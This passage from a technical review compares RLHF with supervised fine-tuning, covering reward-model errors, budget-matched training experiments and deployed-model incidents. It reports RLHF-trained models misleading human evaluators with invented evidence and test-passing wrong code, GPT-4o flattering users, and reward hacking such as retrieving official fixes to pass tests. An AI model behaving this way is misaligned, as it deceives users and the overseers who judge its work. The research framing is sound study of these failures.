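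Shang and colleagues used this to design an accuracy measure that doesn't penalise a misranked pair if the rejected answer still scores below the policy's average, since training won't make that answer more likely. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so anyone choosing a reward model still has to try it on the policy in question.

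### Repairing the data and the reward model

The easiest repair is to filter the data, as Lin and colleagues do by keeping only the pairs with large estimated score gaps. But a filter based on a biased model may keep the pairs that teach the bias. Singhal and colleagues' results suggest this danger, because their models' most confident predictions were the ones that followed length. When they trained on low-confidence pairs instead, the correlation with length fell, but so did accuracy, from 70% to 59.5% on Stack Exchange.

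They had more success adding data. They took the rejected answer to a prompt and labelled it as better than a good answer to a different prompt, so that the reward model had to learn to score relevance. This cut the correlation with length to between 0.35 and 0.43 on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* adds pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature loses. This reduced how often the reward model conflicted with people's choices from 39% to 33% and kept the RewardBench score about the same, but the method requires trainers to know which feature to target.

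*The Benefits of Diversity* trains on ratings as well as comparisons, which could in principle help a reward model learn that two answers are equally good. The Ties domain tests this, among other things. Training on ratings wouldn't correct a preference that affects both ratings and choices, such as the one for an assertive tone that Hosking and colleagues found in ratings.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, look for reward model errors without specifying them in advance. Their method, REFORM, starts with a policy trained to write good answers. At each step, it picks one of the policy's most probable next tokens that lowers the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent. The result should be a good answer with a bad score. REFORM uses the same approach with a second policy, trained on reversed preferences, to produce bad answers with good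 scores. It then adds the answers that the reward model ranks wrongly to the training data, with the correct labels, and trains a new reward model.

On HH-RLHF, this added about 4,300 pairs to 42,500. The new reward model was less easily misled, on average, when the researchers padded answers or repeated or misspelled harmful words, though it did slightly worse when they capitalised them. Accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on ordinary test pairs and from 68.8% to 67.0% on a second safety dataset. Each test set had 512 pairs, so drops of this size could be due to chance. No person checked the new labels. They depend on the assumption that a policy trained to be good writes good answers, so a bias in the original comparisons can pass into the policy and then into the pairs meant to correct it. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label the generated answers, which would address this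 but add the usual expense of human labelling.

### What a fixed test misses

Every test described here uses a fixed set of answers, while reinforcement learning keeps producing new ones. A good test score can be misleading even before reinforcement learning starts. For example, Razin and colleagues' reward model trained on UltraFeedback was much less accurate on the policy's own answers than on a fixed test set.

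Rare errors are even harder to catch. RewardBench 2 contains roughly 7,500 answers. If one answer in 10,000 has an odd trait that the reward model greatly overrates, the benchmark has a nearly even chance of containing no example of it, and a single example would barely change the score. A policy that generates millions of answers during training will produce the trait hundreds of times, and optimisation can then make it common.

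## Training experiments: demonstrations and comparisons on the same budget

Fixed tests can miss errors that only appear under optimisation, so the direct way to measure the harm from comparisons and reward models is to train policies and compare their answers. Fair experiments are rare because RLHF normally follows SFT, so a policy trained with RLHF has usually benefited from more human labour. Whoever judges the answers may also have the same biases as the people who supplied the labels.

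### Early results

The summarisation experiments by Stiennon and colleagues provided the first strong evidence for RLHF in language models. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF policy to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT policy ten times the size. They gave full marks to 45% of the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF policy and 20% of those from an SFT policy of the same size. The RLHF summaries were longer, which explains about a third of the gap between these two policies.

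But the two methods didn't have the same data. The SFT policies were trained on about 117,000 summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, which cost the researchers nothing. The RLHF policies started from that training and also used about 65,000 comparisons, which took trained labelers thousands of hours. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations because of the expense. Their result shows that adding paid comparisons improved on training with the free summaries alone, but it doesn't show what the same labelers would have achieved by writing summaries.

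Ouyang and colleagues reported that labelers found InstructGPT's answers more appropriate than GPT-3's and better at following explicit constraints. GPT-3 wasn't fine-tuned on their human data, so this difference includes any effect of the SFT stage.

*LIMA* (2023), the standard counter-example, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations and no comparisons. Judges preferred the model's answers to those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, more often than the reverse. Its answers were at least as good as those of Google's Bard 58% of the time, though Claude and GPT-4 generally did better. It gave unsafe answers to 6 of 30 sensitive prompts, more often when the harmful intent was only implied.

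LIMA and the models it was compared with differed in pretraining and data as well as in method, so this comparison can't settle the question either. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) noted that the literature still lacked a comprehensive comparison of how RLHF and SFT models improve with scale.

### What a win rate measures

Most of these results are *win rates*, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a policy's answer to a reference answer. A win rate works for tasks with no single correct answer, but it depends on the reference. The figures of 61% and 43% against the same summaries don't directly measure how often the first policy would beat the second. If the Bradley-Terry rule holds, the first policy's odds of beating the second are $(0.61/0.39)/(0.43/0.57)\approx2.1$, so it would win about 67% of the time.

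Random mistakes by the judge move the measured win rate towards 50%, just as noisy labels lower a reward model's measured accuracy. If the judge errs on 16% of pairs, a true win rate of 70% would be measured as about 64%.

Bias can make a policy look better when it is worse. Take the earlier example in which RLHF raises the rate of flattery from 20% to 65%, and people pick a flattering answer over a correction 62% of the time. Suppose the same people now compare the two policies, choosing at random when both answers are of the same kind. The RLHF policy flatters while the SFT policy corrects in 52% of pairs, and the reverse happens in 7%. The RLHF policy's win rate is then

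$$0.52\times0.62+0.07\times0.38+0.41\times0.5\approx55\%.$$

A judge who always preferred the correction would give it about 28%. Adding more judges with the same preferences would only make the 55% estimate more precise.

### Dividing one budget

Raghavendra and colleagues came closest to a fair test of demonstrations against comparisons. They asked how a developer with a pretrained model, plenty of prompts and a fixed labeling budget should divide that budget between the two. In over 1,000 training runs, they varied the total from 100 to 20,000 examples and the share of demonstrations from 0% to 100%, in steps of 25 percentage points. They trained each policy with SFT on the demonstrations and then, in the main experiments, with DPO on the comparisons. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with smaller versions as a check.

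The experiments covered four tasks, with separate training for each. For summarisation and general helpfulness, OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the policy's answers with reference answers. For instruction following and grade-school mathematics, the measure was accuracy, checked against rules and known answers. Within each task, the demonstrations and comparisons came from the same source, either people or a language model, so that a difference in source wouldn't favour one kind of label.

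With fewer than about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. As the budget grew, the best mixtures contained more comparisons. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, a set of 5,000 examples (1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons) did about as well as a set of 20,000 (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons). The larger set had more of both, so either the extra demonstrations added almost nothing, or so much SFT made the later comparisons less effective.

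Training on comparisons alone, by applying DPO directly to pretrained models, worked badly. It barely improved the smaller models on any task. The 8-billion-parameter model eventually improved at summarizing and following instructions, but only modestly at mathematics. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations before DPO raised performance on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, by 15–20%.

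To find out why, the researchers read 50 of the answers. The pretrained model often gave only a final answer, even when told to reason step by step. After DPO on 10,000 comparisons, it showed its reasoning more often but still didn't reliably follow the required format. Raghavendra and colleagues think DPO's pull towards the starting policy discourages such a large change of style, and weakening that pull helped slightly. Another possible reason, given the form of the DPO loss, is that a comparison between two worked solutions does nothing to make worked solutions more likely than bare answers, whereas a demonstration does so directly.

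These results treat a demonstration and a comparison as equally expensive. For mathematics and instruction following, the researchers also replotted the results with demonstrations costing ten, five, two, one and one-fifth times as much as comparisons. At most of these prices, it was best to buy some demonstrations first and spend the rest on comparisons. Buying only demonstrations was better only at small budgets or when they were much cheaper than comparisons. This is partly because the money for 1,000 demonstrations buys 2,000 comparisons if demonstrations cost twice as much, but only 200 if they cost a fifth as much. WebGPT's annotation times imply that a demonstration costs 1.5 times as much as a comparison, which is within the range where a mixture did well.

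Besides DPO, the study tested Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer, and found a similar pattern. Neither method uses a reward model, so the experiments leave out both the errors a reward model adds and any benefit it brings. GPT-4o's preferences may also have influenced the results for summaries and helpfulness. They can't explain the gains on the other two tasks, but in mathematics even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone.

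### Adding a reward model to the same comparisons

Swamy and colleagues kept the human comparisons fixed and tested what a reward model adds. They trained Pythia, a family of open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. They trained a policy with DPO and a separate reward model, both from the same SFT policy and the same comparisons. Then they had a policy write 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. This version of online DPO needed no new human labels.

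Online DPO beat ordinary DPO even though both used the same optimiser and settings. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gap in win rate stayed at roughly 10–12 points when the researchers used smaller fractions of the comparisons. Their equivalence theorem had predicted a tie, so they tested several explanations for the gap.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online DPO simply trains for longer | Match the number of training steps | The gap remained |
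| Its answers exploit GPT-4o's tastes | Measure the policy's fit to the human comparisons and its distance from the starting policy | Online DPO still did better |
| Redundant samples make the search easier | Nearly triple the number of prompts for online training | Almost no further gain |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Train only on pairs written by the SFT policy | Online DPO still improved an existing DPO policy |
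| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | Test them on familiar kinds of answer too | They were already more accurate there |

In the experiment with less varied data, online DPO only roughly matched ordinary DPO when it started from the SFT policy, so variety may account for part of the original gap. The second test rules out a quirk of GPT-4o as the explanation, but not a bias in the human choices, since a policy that fits biased choices more closely also does better on that measure. Swamy and colleagues say these factors are hard to exclude completely. They also considered whether DPO fails to keep the policy near its starting point, but the gap appeared even though both methods used the same regulariser.

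The researchers favor the explanation that judging a summary is simpler to learn than writing one. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's size, which fits this idea. The researchers then looked for tasks where the advantage should disappear. When the summaries were only two words long, online DPO gained about one point at most. It gained nothing when they replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference.

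Both results match the prediction, but other explanations could account for them too. A two-word summary may leave little room for improvement. To predict ROUGE-L well, a reward model would need information about each post's reference summary, and an inaccurate reward model wouldn't help whichever explanation is correct. The size of the main effect is better established than its cause. At least in this setting, the benefit of a separate reward model outweighed the error it added.

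### Human and AI-made comparisons at the same cost

Banerjee and colleagues asked whether a developer should spend a fixed sum on human comparisons or AI-made ones. They took three pretrained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and trained each with SFT on the preferred answers from a set of comparisons, then with DPO on the full pairs. At their estimated prices, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons, or roughly 98,000 AI-made ones for helpfulness or 51,000 for summarisation. They then used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to judge 2,048 answers from each policy against reference answers.

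AI-made comparisons did at least as well as human ones at every budget up to $1,000. On helpfulness, most of the benefit of AI-made comparisons came from the first few hundred dollars. Beyond that, two of the models levelled off and the third, Olmo-3-7B, dropped from a win rate of 88% to 79%. Human comparisons from HelpSteer3 barely changed the models at these budgets, but 10,000 of them, costing $13,000, beat the best AI-made result for two of the three models.

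On summarisation, human comparisons were still behind at a budget of $13,000. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best win rates were 59% with human data and 72% with AI-made data. Splitting the $13,000 between the two sources gave 52–56%, worse than either alone.

Qwen-2.5-7B got worse before it got better. These are its win rates after training on human comparisons of summaries:

| Human comparisons | Estimated cost | Win rate |
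| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

One model's win rate fell after training on the first few hundred comparisons and took about 6,000 to recover. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the small dataset damaged a skill the model already had. The other two models started with win rates near zero, so they had no comparable skill to lose. Each run applied both SFT and DPO to the same data, so the win rates don't show which stage caused the fall.

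Price doesn't fully explain the advantage of AI-made data. Most of the improvement came within the first 5,000 or so AI-made comparisons of summaries, which cost $100, while Qwen had only just recovered after 6,000 human comparisons. But the datasets differed in their summaries as well as their labels. The human labelers had compared summaries by Reddit users and by OpenAI's models from 2020, while a much newer model wrote the summaries in the AI-made data. SFT on those newer summaries may have taught the policies to write better ones, regardless of who judged the pairs.

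The judging may also have favoured the policies trained on AI-made data. The judge was told to penalise padding, repetition and exposed reasoning heavily, and these policies wrote shorter summaries, averaging 92 tokens compared with 213 for those trained on human data. The judge agreed with each of two human annotators on 66–78% of summary pairs and 72–76% of helpfulness pairs, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. This supports using the judge as a substitute for a typical reader, but it doesn't rule out that the judge shares preferences with the model that labelled the training pairs.

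Human data also varied a great deal. Training on the Reddit comments in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset left all three models below their untrained win rates. Restricting the topics and keeping only pairs with a large gap in votes didn't fix this. SFT picks up the forum style of such comments, and comments get votes for being funny or visible as well as for being helpful.

### New prompts and varied answers

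A policy may do well on prompts like those in its training data and badly on others. When Stiennon and colleagues tested their Reddit-trained policies on news articles, the RLHF policies did much better than the SFT ones. The largest RLHF policy did nearly as well as an SFT policy of the same size trained on news summaries, although its own summaries were only about half as long.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found the same trade-off more generally. RLHF generalised better than SFT to inputs unlike the training data, but reduced the diversity of the answers.

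Newer work attributes much of SFT's weakness on new prompts to narrow data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that SFT matched or exceeded reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks when the demonstrations used varied instructions and showed their reasoning. With fixed instructions, the model had learned to rely on the surface wording. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reaches a compatible theoretical result in a simplified model with $K$ possible methods of answering. SFT's error on unfamiliar prompts shrinks as $1/K^3$ if every method those prompts need has a probability of at least $1/\log K$ in the training data. With 1,000 methods, the threshold is about 14%, so at most six methods could meet it for any one type of problem.

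Both studies concern problems with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning doesn't depend on a reward model fitted to human choices. They show that SFT on good demonstrations can perform better than earlier comparisons suggested, but they don't show how SFT would compare with RLHF on open-ended requests.

The loss of diversity is easier to explain, since RLHF concentrates probability on the answers that score highest. This is useful when one answer is correct, but less useful for a story or a question where readers want different things.

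Reinforcement learning can narrow the variety of a model's answers even when the reward contains no human error. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards in mathematics. Both reduced the variety of answers, but reinforcement learning reduced it much more and left more problems that the model couldn't solve in repeated attempts. Narrowing alone therefore doesn't show that a reward model is faulty.

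SFT can also narrow a policy if it goes on too long. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares a moderately trained model with one trained until its loss was almost zero. On competition mathematics problems, the longer training raised the share solved on the first try from 15.2% to 15.8%, but lowered the share solved in at least one of several tries from 30.5% to 27.0%. Overtraining like this leaves later reinforcement learning fewer correct answers to reward. It may also help explain why Raghavendra and colleagues' largest sets of demonstrations helped so little.

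The effect of training on diversity also depends on how diversity is measured. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in the model's next-token predictions from variety among its finished answers, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

### When wrong answers become more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best test of whether human approval can mislead. It compared SFT policies with the same policies after RLHF, on tasks where the researchers knew the right answers and the evaluators didn't. In one task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to judge the answer. In the other, the policy wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge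 it and could run it on their own test cases.

For the passages, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on users' general preferences on Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of arguments about such passages. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate the few simple tests that evaluators usually wrote.

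| | Passages, general reward model | Passages, specialised reward model | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in approval after RLHF | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In all three cases, RLHF raised approval by 6 to 14 points but barely improved correctness, so approval alone would have overstated how much better the policies had become. With the specialised reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

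After RLHF, the policies' wrong answers were harder to recognise. The SFT policy sometimes started out defending one option and ended up defending the other, while the RLHF policy argued more consistently and invented more plausible evidence. The RLHF policy's wrong programs were more tangled, with fewer helper functions, and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, the RLHF program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the SFT program passed 58%, but the SFT program was the one that failed the evaluator's first test.

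Evaluators spent slightly longer on the RLHF programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. Nor do a few gullible people, since the error rate rose for 71–90% of evaluators, depending on the setting. When Wen and colleagues trained with true correctness as the reward, correctness improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

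The experiment used 7-billion-parameter models, 250 questions per task and, for programming, only ten evaluators. The tasks were hard to judge in the time allowed, and evaluators with more time would presumably accept fewer wrong answers. The programming result shows the effect of optimising a policy for a hurried person's tests, but not the effect of using a learned reward model.

People do notice cruder failures. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized an early policy too far against its reward model, labelers increasingly rejected its summaries, even though the reward model still predicted a high preference for them. Human win rates can therefore reveal this kind of failure. Wen and colleagues' results concern errors that people miss, which can raise both the reward and the win rate. Win rates from a language-model judge have the same weakness if the judge favors the same misleading features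 as the annotators.

### The comparison still missing

None of these studies both compares SFT with full RLHF at equal annotation cost and judges the result by objective truth, but each does part of this.

| Study | Equal budgets for demonstrations and comparisons | Separate reward model | Answers checked against objective truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stiennon and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
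| Raghavendra and colleagues | Yes | No | On two of four tasks |
| Swamy and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Banerjee and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Wen and colleagues | No | For passages only | Yes |

Swamy and colleagues' 10–12 points are differences in GPT-4o's preferences on summaries, so they don't show how much a reward model would have raised Raghavendra and colleagues' mathematics scores.

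The missing experiment wouldn't need to be huge. It could compare three policies, each trained on $20,000 worth of data. The first could learn from 20,000 demonstrations at $1 each. The second could learn from 5,000 demonstrations and about 22,000 comparisons at $0.67 each, using a reward model and reinforcement learning. The third could use the same data as the second but train with DPO, which would separate the effect of the comparisons from that of the reward model. Detecting a three-point difference in accuracy would take roughly 4,400 questions per policy, which a program could mark.

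The annotators would have to work without the answer key, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did. Developers who have such a key can train on it directly as a verifiable reward, so the experiment would be most useful as a guide to tasks without one, where developers must rely on human judgement and can't measure how much it has misled them.

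## Observations of deployed systems

Deployed chatbots show what happens when a company trains on rewards at full scale, though outsiders can't repeat the training or inspect the rewards. OpenAI has published accounts of two faults that it traced to its reward signals. The first was flattery of users, which led it to withdraw a version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The second, which it explained in 2026, was that several later models kept mentioning goblins.

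### The GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday night OpenAI was changing the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

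OpenAI had trained the model in the usual order, first with SFT on answers "written by humans or existing models" and then with reinforcement learning against a weighted mix of reward signals. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how the model used memory (what the chatbot retains about a user) and brought in fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

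Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but testing changes one at a time can miss their combined effect. Suppose the combined reward scores a flattering answer 0.5 points below a frank one, and each of three changes narrows the gap by 0.2 points. After any one change, the flattering answer still scores 0.3 points lower, so training makes flattery rarer. After all three, it scores 0.1 points higher, so training makes flattery more common.

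OpenAI's standard tests of the combined model looked good, but none of its pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it, though some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the model anyway and later described that decision as "the wrong call". Its A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so this one relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward. A policy that has learned to please raters should do well on such a test, like the flattering policy with the 55% win rate in the earlier example.

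The company's account makes this cause plausible but doesn't establish it. OpenAI calls the explanation an "early assessment". *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and didn't mention a new reward signal. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called that first post "relatively thin" and welcomed the second. OpenAI blames user feedback in both posts, but in neither does it report training the same update again without the thumbs signal, which would settle the matter. The version that OpenAI restored isn't a proper control because it lacked all the update's changes, not just the thumbs signal.

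Even if the thumbs signal caused the flattery, the case is stronger evidence against approval ratings than against pairwise comparisons. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, and it comes from the user whom the answer may be flattering. OpenAI doesn't say what its primary reward signal was, but if it was a reward model fitted to comparisons, that model was restraining the flattery.

### The goblins

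The second fault did much less harm, and there is better evidence about it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins with GPT-5.1, which users found oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal tics and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Mentions of these creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI noticed that they were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality with instructions to be playful. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". These figures imply that Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

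The instructions to be playful explain part of this. To find the rest of the explanation, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. That percentage measures how widespread the bias was across datasets, not how large it was.

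OpenAI applied this reward only to answers written under the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. Shapira and colleagues' theorem can explain the rise under the Nerdy instructions, where the reward favoured the words, but it treats each prompt separately and so doesn't predict the rise without them. But the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change that earns reward on one kind of prompt can affect answers to others.

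This evidence is stronger than that in the GPT-4o case, because OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks and followed both conditions through training. But OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward. It also doesn't say whether that reward came from a model fitted to human choices, an AI judge or something else, so the fault in the reward may have had nothing to do with human labels.

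Neither case shows how common such faults are. Users and staff noticed both faults, and companies choose which faults to publish. An error that users like, or can't see, is much less likely to become public. OpenAI also deployed no otherwise identical version of either model trained by SFT alone for comparison.

### How a reward's bias enters the demonstrations

The overuse of "goblin" spread from reinforcement learning to SFT. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward makes a word more common in the policy's answers, some of those answers become demonstrations for SFT, and SFT then makes the model more likely to use the word. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

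Such a loop grows faster when more of the demonstrations come from earlier models. Suppose that a word naturally appears in 1 answer in 1,000, and that each round of reinforcement learning doubles its frequency. If people write all the demonstrations, every generation of the model starts at 1 in 1,000 and ends at 2 in 1,000. If the previous generation writes them all, the fifth generation ends at 32 in 1,000. If people write half, the fifth generation ends at 6 in 1,000 and the frequency keeps rising slowly. If people write three-quarters, the frequency never passes 3 in 1,000.

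OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell. GPT-5.5 never offered that personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without it. The demonstrations probably contributed, but they may not be the whole cause. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had identified the reward, and the company doesn't say whether that reward was still in use. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

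Many other developers use demonstrations written by models. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026) describes an Amazon project that trained on 9 million examples from 17 public datasets, several of which contain answers by models such as DeepSeek-R1. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that NVIDIA used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write solutions to science and mathematics problems, and another model to grade them for correctness. The solutions were used to train a teacher for NVIDIA's own model. This grading can catch wrong answers, but it would still accept a correct answer that contains a verbal tic.

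The source of an inherited trait can be hard to find. Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Mellum 2*, report that early versions of their coding model consistently said that Google had made them, although JetBrains had developed the model and had used no Google models to generate data. JetBrains fixed the problem by adding demonstrations with the right name.

*GLM-5* (2026) reports that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, added answers by human experts to the reinforcement-learning stage as examples of good style, because optimising only on model-written answers tends to produce verbose and formulaic text. SFT on demonstrations from models already trained with RLHF isn't free of reward-model error, even when the developer never trains a reward model.

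### What developers use now

Kojic and colleagues followed SFT with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, using about 260,000 prompts that cover code, mathematics, tool use, precise instructions, reasoning puzzles and factual questions. They say a program can check the answer to every prompt, so they didn't need a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". However, the system that marks the answers also uses an AI judge for free-form text.

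JetBrains made one version of its model that answers directly and one that reasons first. It didn't train a version with RLHF, so its results don't show how much noise it avoided, but they do show what reinforcement learning changed.

| Score before and after reinforcement learning | Direct version | Reasoning version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics | 29.9% → 41.7% | 20.0% → 58.4% |
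| Tool use over several turns | 43.1% → 66.3% | 60.5% → 69.4% |
| Competitive programming | 30.9% → 37.2% | 75.1% → 69.9% |
| Harmful answers on a safety test (lower is better) | 8.4% → 23.1% | 12.2% → 20.6% |

Most of the skills with a check improved, but safety got worse. Kojic and colleagues attribute this to a known tendency of preference optimisation to weaken refusals. That is odd, because they had optimised for checks rather than preferences. A likelier explanation is that none of their six kinds of task rewarded refusing a harmful request. They also used no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective discouraged the policy from losing the refusals it had learned in SFT.

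Style also drifted in an early run. The direct version began writing out its thinking, and its mathematics answers contained an average of 7.3 words such as "wait" and "hmm". Correct answers earned the reward even when they rambled. JetBrains added a penalty for these words, which reduced the average to 0.6. A verifiable reward removes the error of a learned score, but developers have to notice for themselves what the check leaves out.

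Developers of general-purpose models still need a way to score open-ended answers. Chang and colleagues use a learned reward model for this in RLHF, the last of their pipeline's seven reinforcement learning stages. Placing RLHF last gives the policy less time to exploit a score that is easy to game. They call Bradley-Terry scores "unbounded and noisy". They preferred RLHF to DPO because the reward model can score the policy's own answers.

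They also had to choose the prompts carefully. Instruction-following prompts were unsuitable because the reward model's scores didn't reliably reflect whether an answer met complicated constraints. With prompts from HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning got worse. They settled on filtered prompts from HH-RLHF and scored the answers with an existing public reward model instead of using the dataset's human labels. In the final run, the win rate on creative writing rose from 39% to 53%, and scores on the few other benchmarks they monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. An AI judge decided the win rates, so they may partly reflect preferences common to the judge and the reward model.

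*GLM-5* describes the choice of reward as a trade-off much like the one between noise and bias. A reward model that outputs a single score gives consistent signals, but the policy can exploit superficial patterns in them. A *generative reward model*, a language model that writes out an evaluation, is harder to exploit but varies more from one judgement to the next. Z.ai uses both types, along with fixed rules.

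NVIDIA also uses generative reward models and still trains them on human comparisons. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a main stage with 21 kinds of task, mostly with verifiable rewards, followed by a separate RLHF stage. NVIDIA built a larger reward model for the larger model that followed, because it had seen bigger and more capable policies increasingly exploit the weaknesses of smaller reward models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* adds that reasoning reward models reduce this problem but that "substantial failure cases still remain". In Gao and colleagues' simulations, larger policies didn't overoptimise more, but the largest had only 6 billion parameters.

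DeepSeek has dropped reward models that output a single score. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says that they require extensive human annotation. For tasks that are easy to verify, the company uses rules and test cases. For other tasks, the policy acts as a generative reward model and grades responses against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. Reinforcement learning improves the policy's judging and writing together, which DeepSeek says works better and needs few human labels. A policy that grades itself may miss its own mistakes, although training it to judge could reduce that risk.

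Human comparisons can be useful even when they don't supply the reward. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* says that preference data shows whether benchmark gains make the model better for its users.

These reports are better evidence of what developers do than of what works best. Each describes a finished product that combines many changes, and companies have little reason to publicise methods that failed. Chang and colleagues are unusual in listing failed experiments, and they acknowledge that some of their conclusions come from experience rather than full controlled tests.

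### When the check is wrong

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that rules for checking answers are hard to write when the answer is a mathematical proof or can be written in many equivalent ways. Software tests can also be faulty. Chang and colleagues mention that Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, needed repairs to 28 of its 89 tasks. Some had outdated dependencies, and others had tests that didn't match the instructions.

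Checks can suffer from both noise and bias. *GLM-5* describes noise that arises when the isolated environment running a program crashes for reasons unrelated to the program. Z.ai discards those results. NVIDIA's coding model could in principle pass the tests by finding the official fix in the project's history, which is closer to bias, so the company deleted the later history and blocked the commands that could download it again.

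Random errors in a check do little damage. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment on programming tasks in which random errors in up to 20% of the results lowered the score by only about 1 point. If a check flips one result in five, correct programs pass 80% of the time and wrong ones 20%. The gap in average reward shrinks from 1 to 0.6, but correct programs still receive more reward on average.

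The training algorithm can magnify small errors. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Many versions then divide the difference by the group's standard deviation. Chang and colleagues point out that, with this division, a single winner among 16 answers is reinforced equally whether it leads by 1 point or by 0.1, so a slight grading error can affect training as much as a real success. In a paired test on web-search tasks, the run without this division scored 55.8 to 64.8 on held-out questions, compared with 49.7 to 58.7 for the run with it.

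Rubrics extend checking to answers that no program can mark, but they bring back a fallible judge. In the version Plesner and colleagues use for medical questions, an AI judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j V_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j},$$

where $V_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, which is negative for faults. Suppose that a rubric gives 5 points for advising emergency care and 3 for asking when the symptoms began, and takes away 4 for an unsafe dose. An answer that advises emergency care and gives an unsafe dose then earns $(5-4)/8\approx0.13$. One wrong verdict about the dose would raise that to 0.63.

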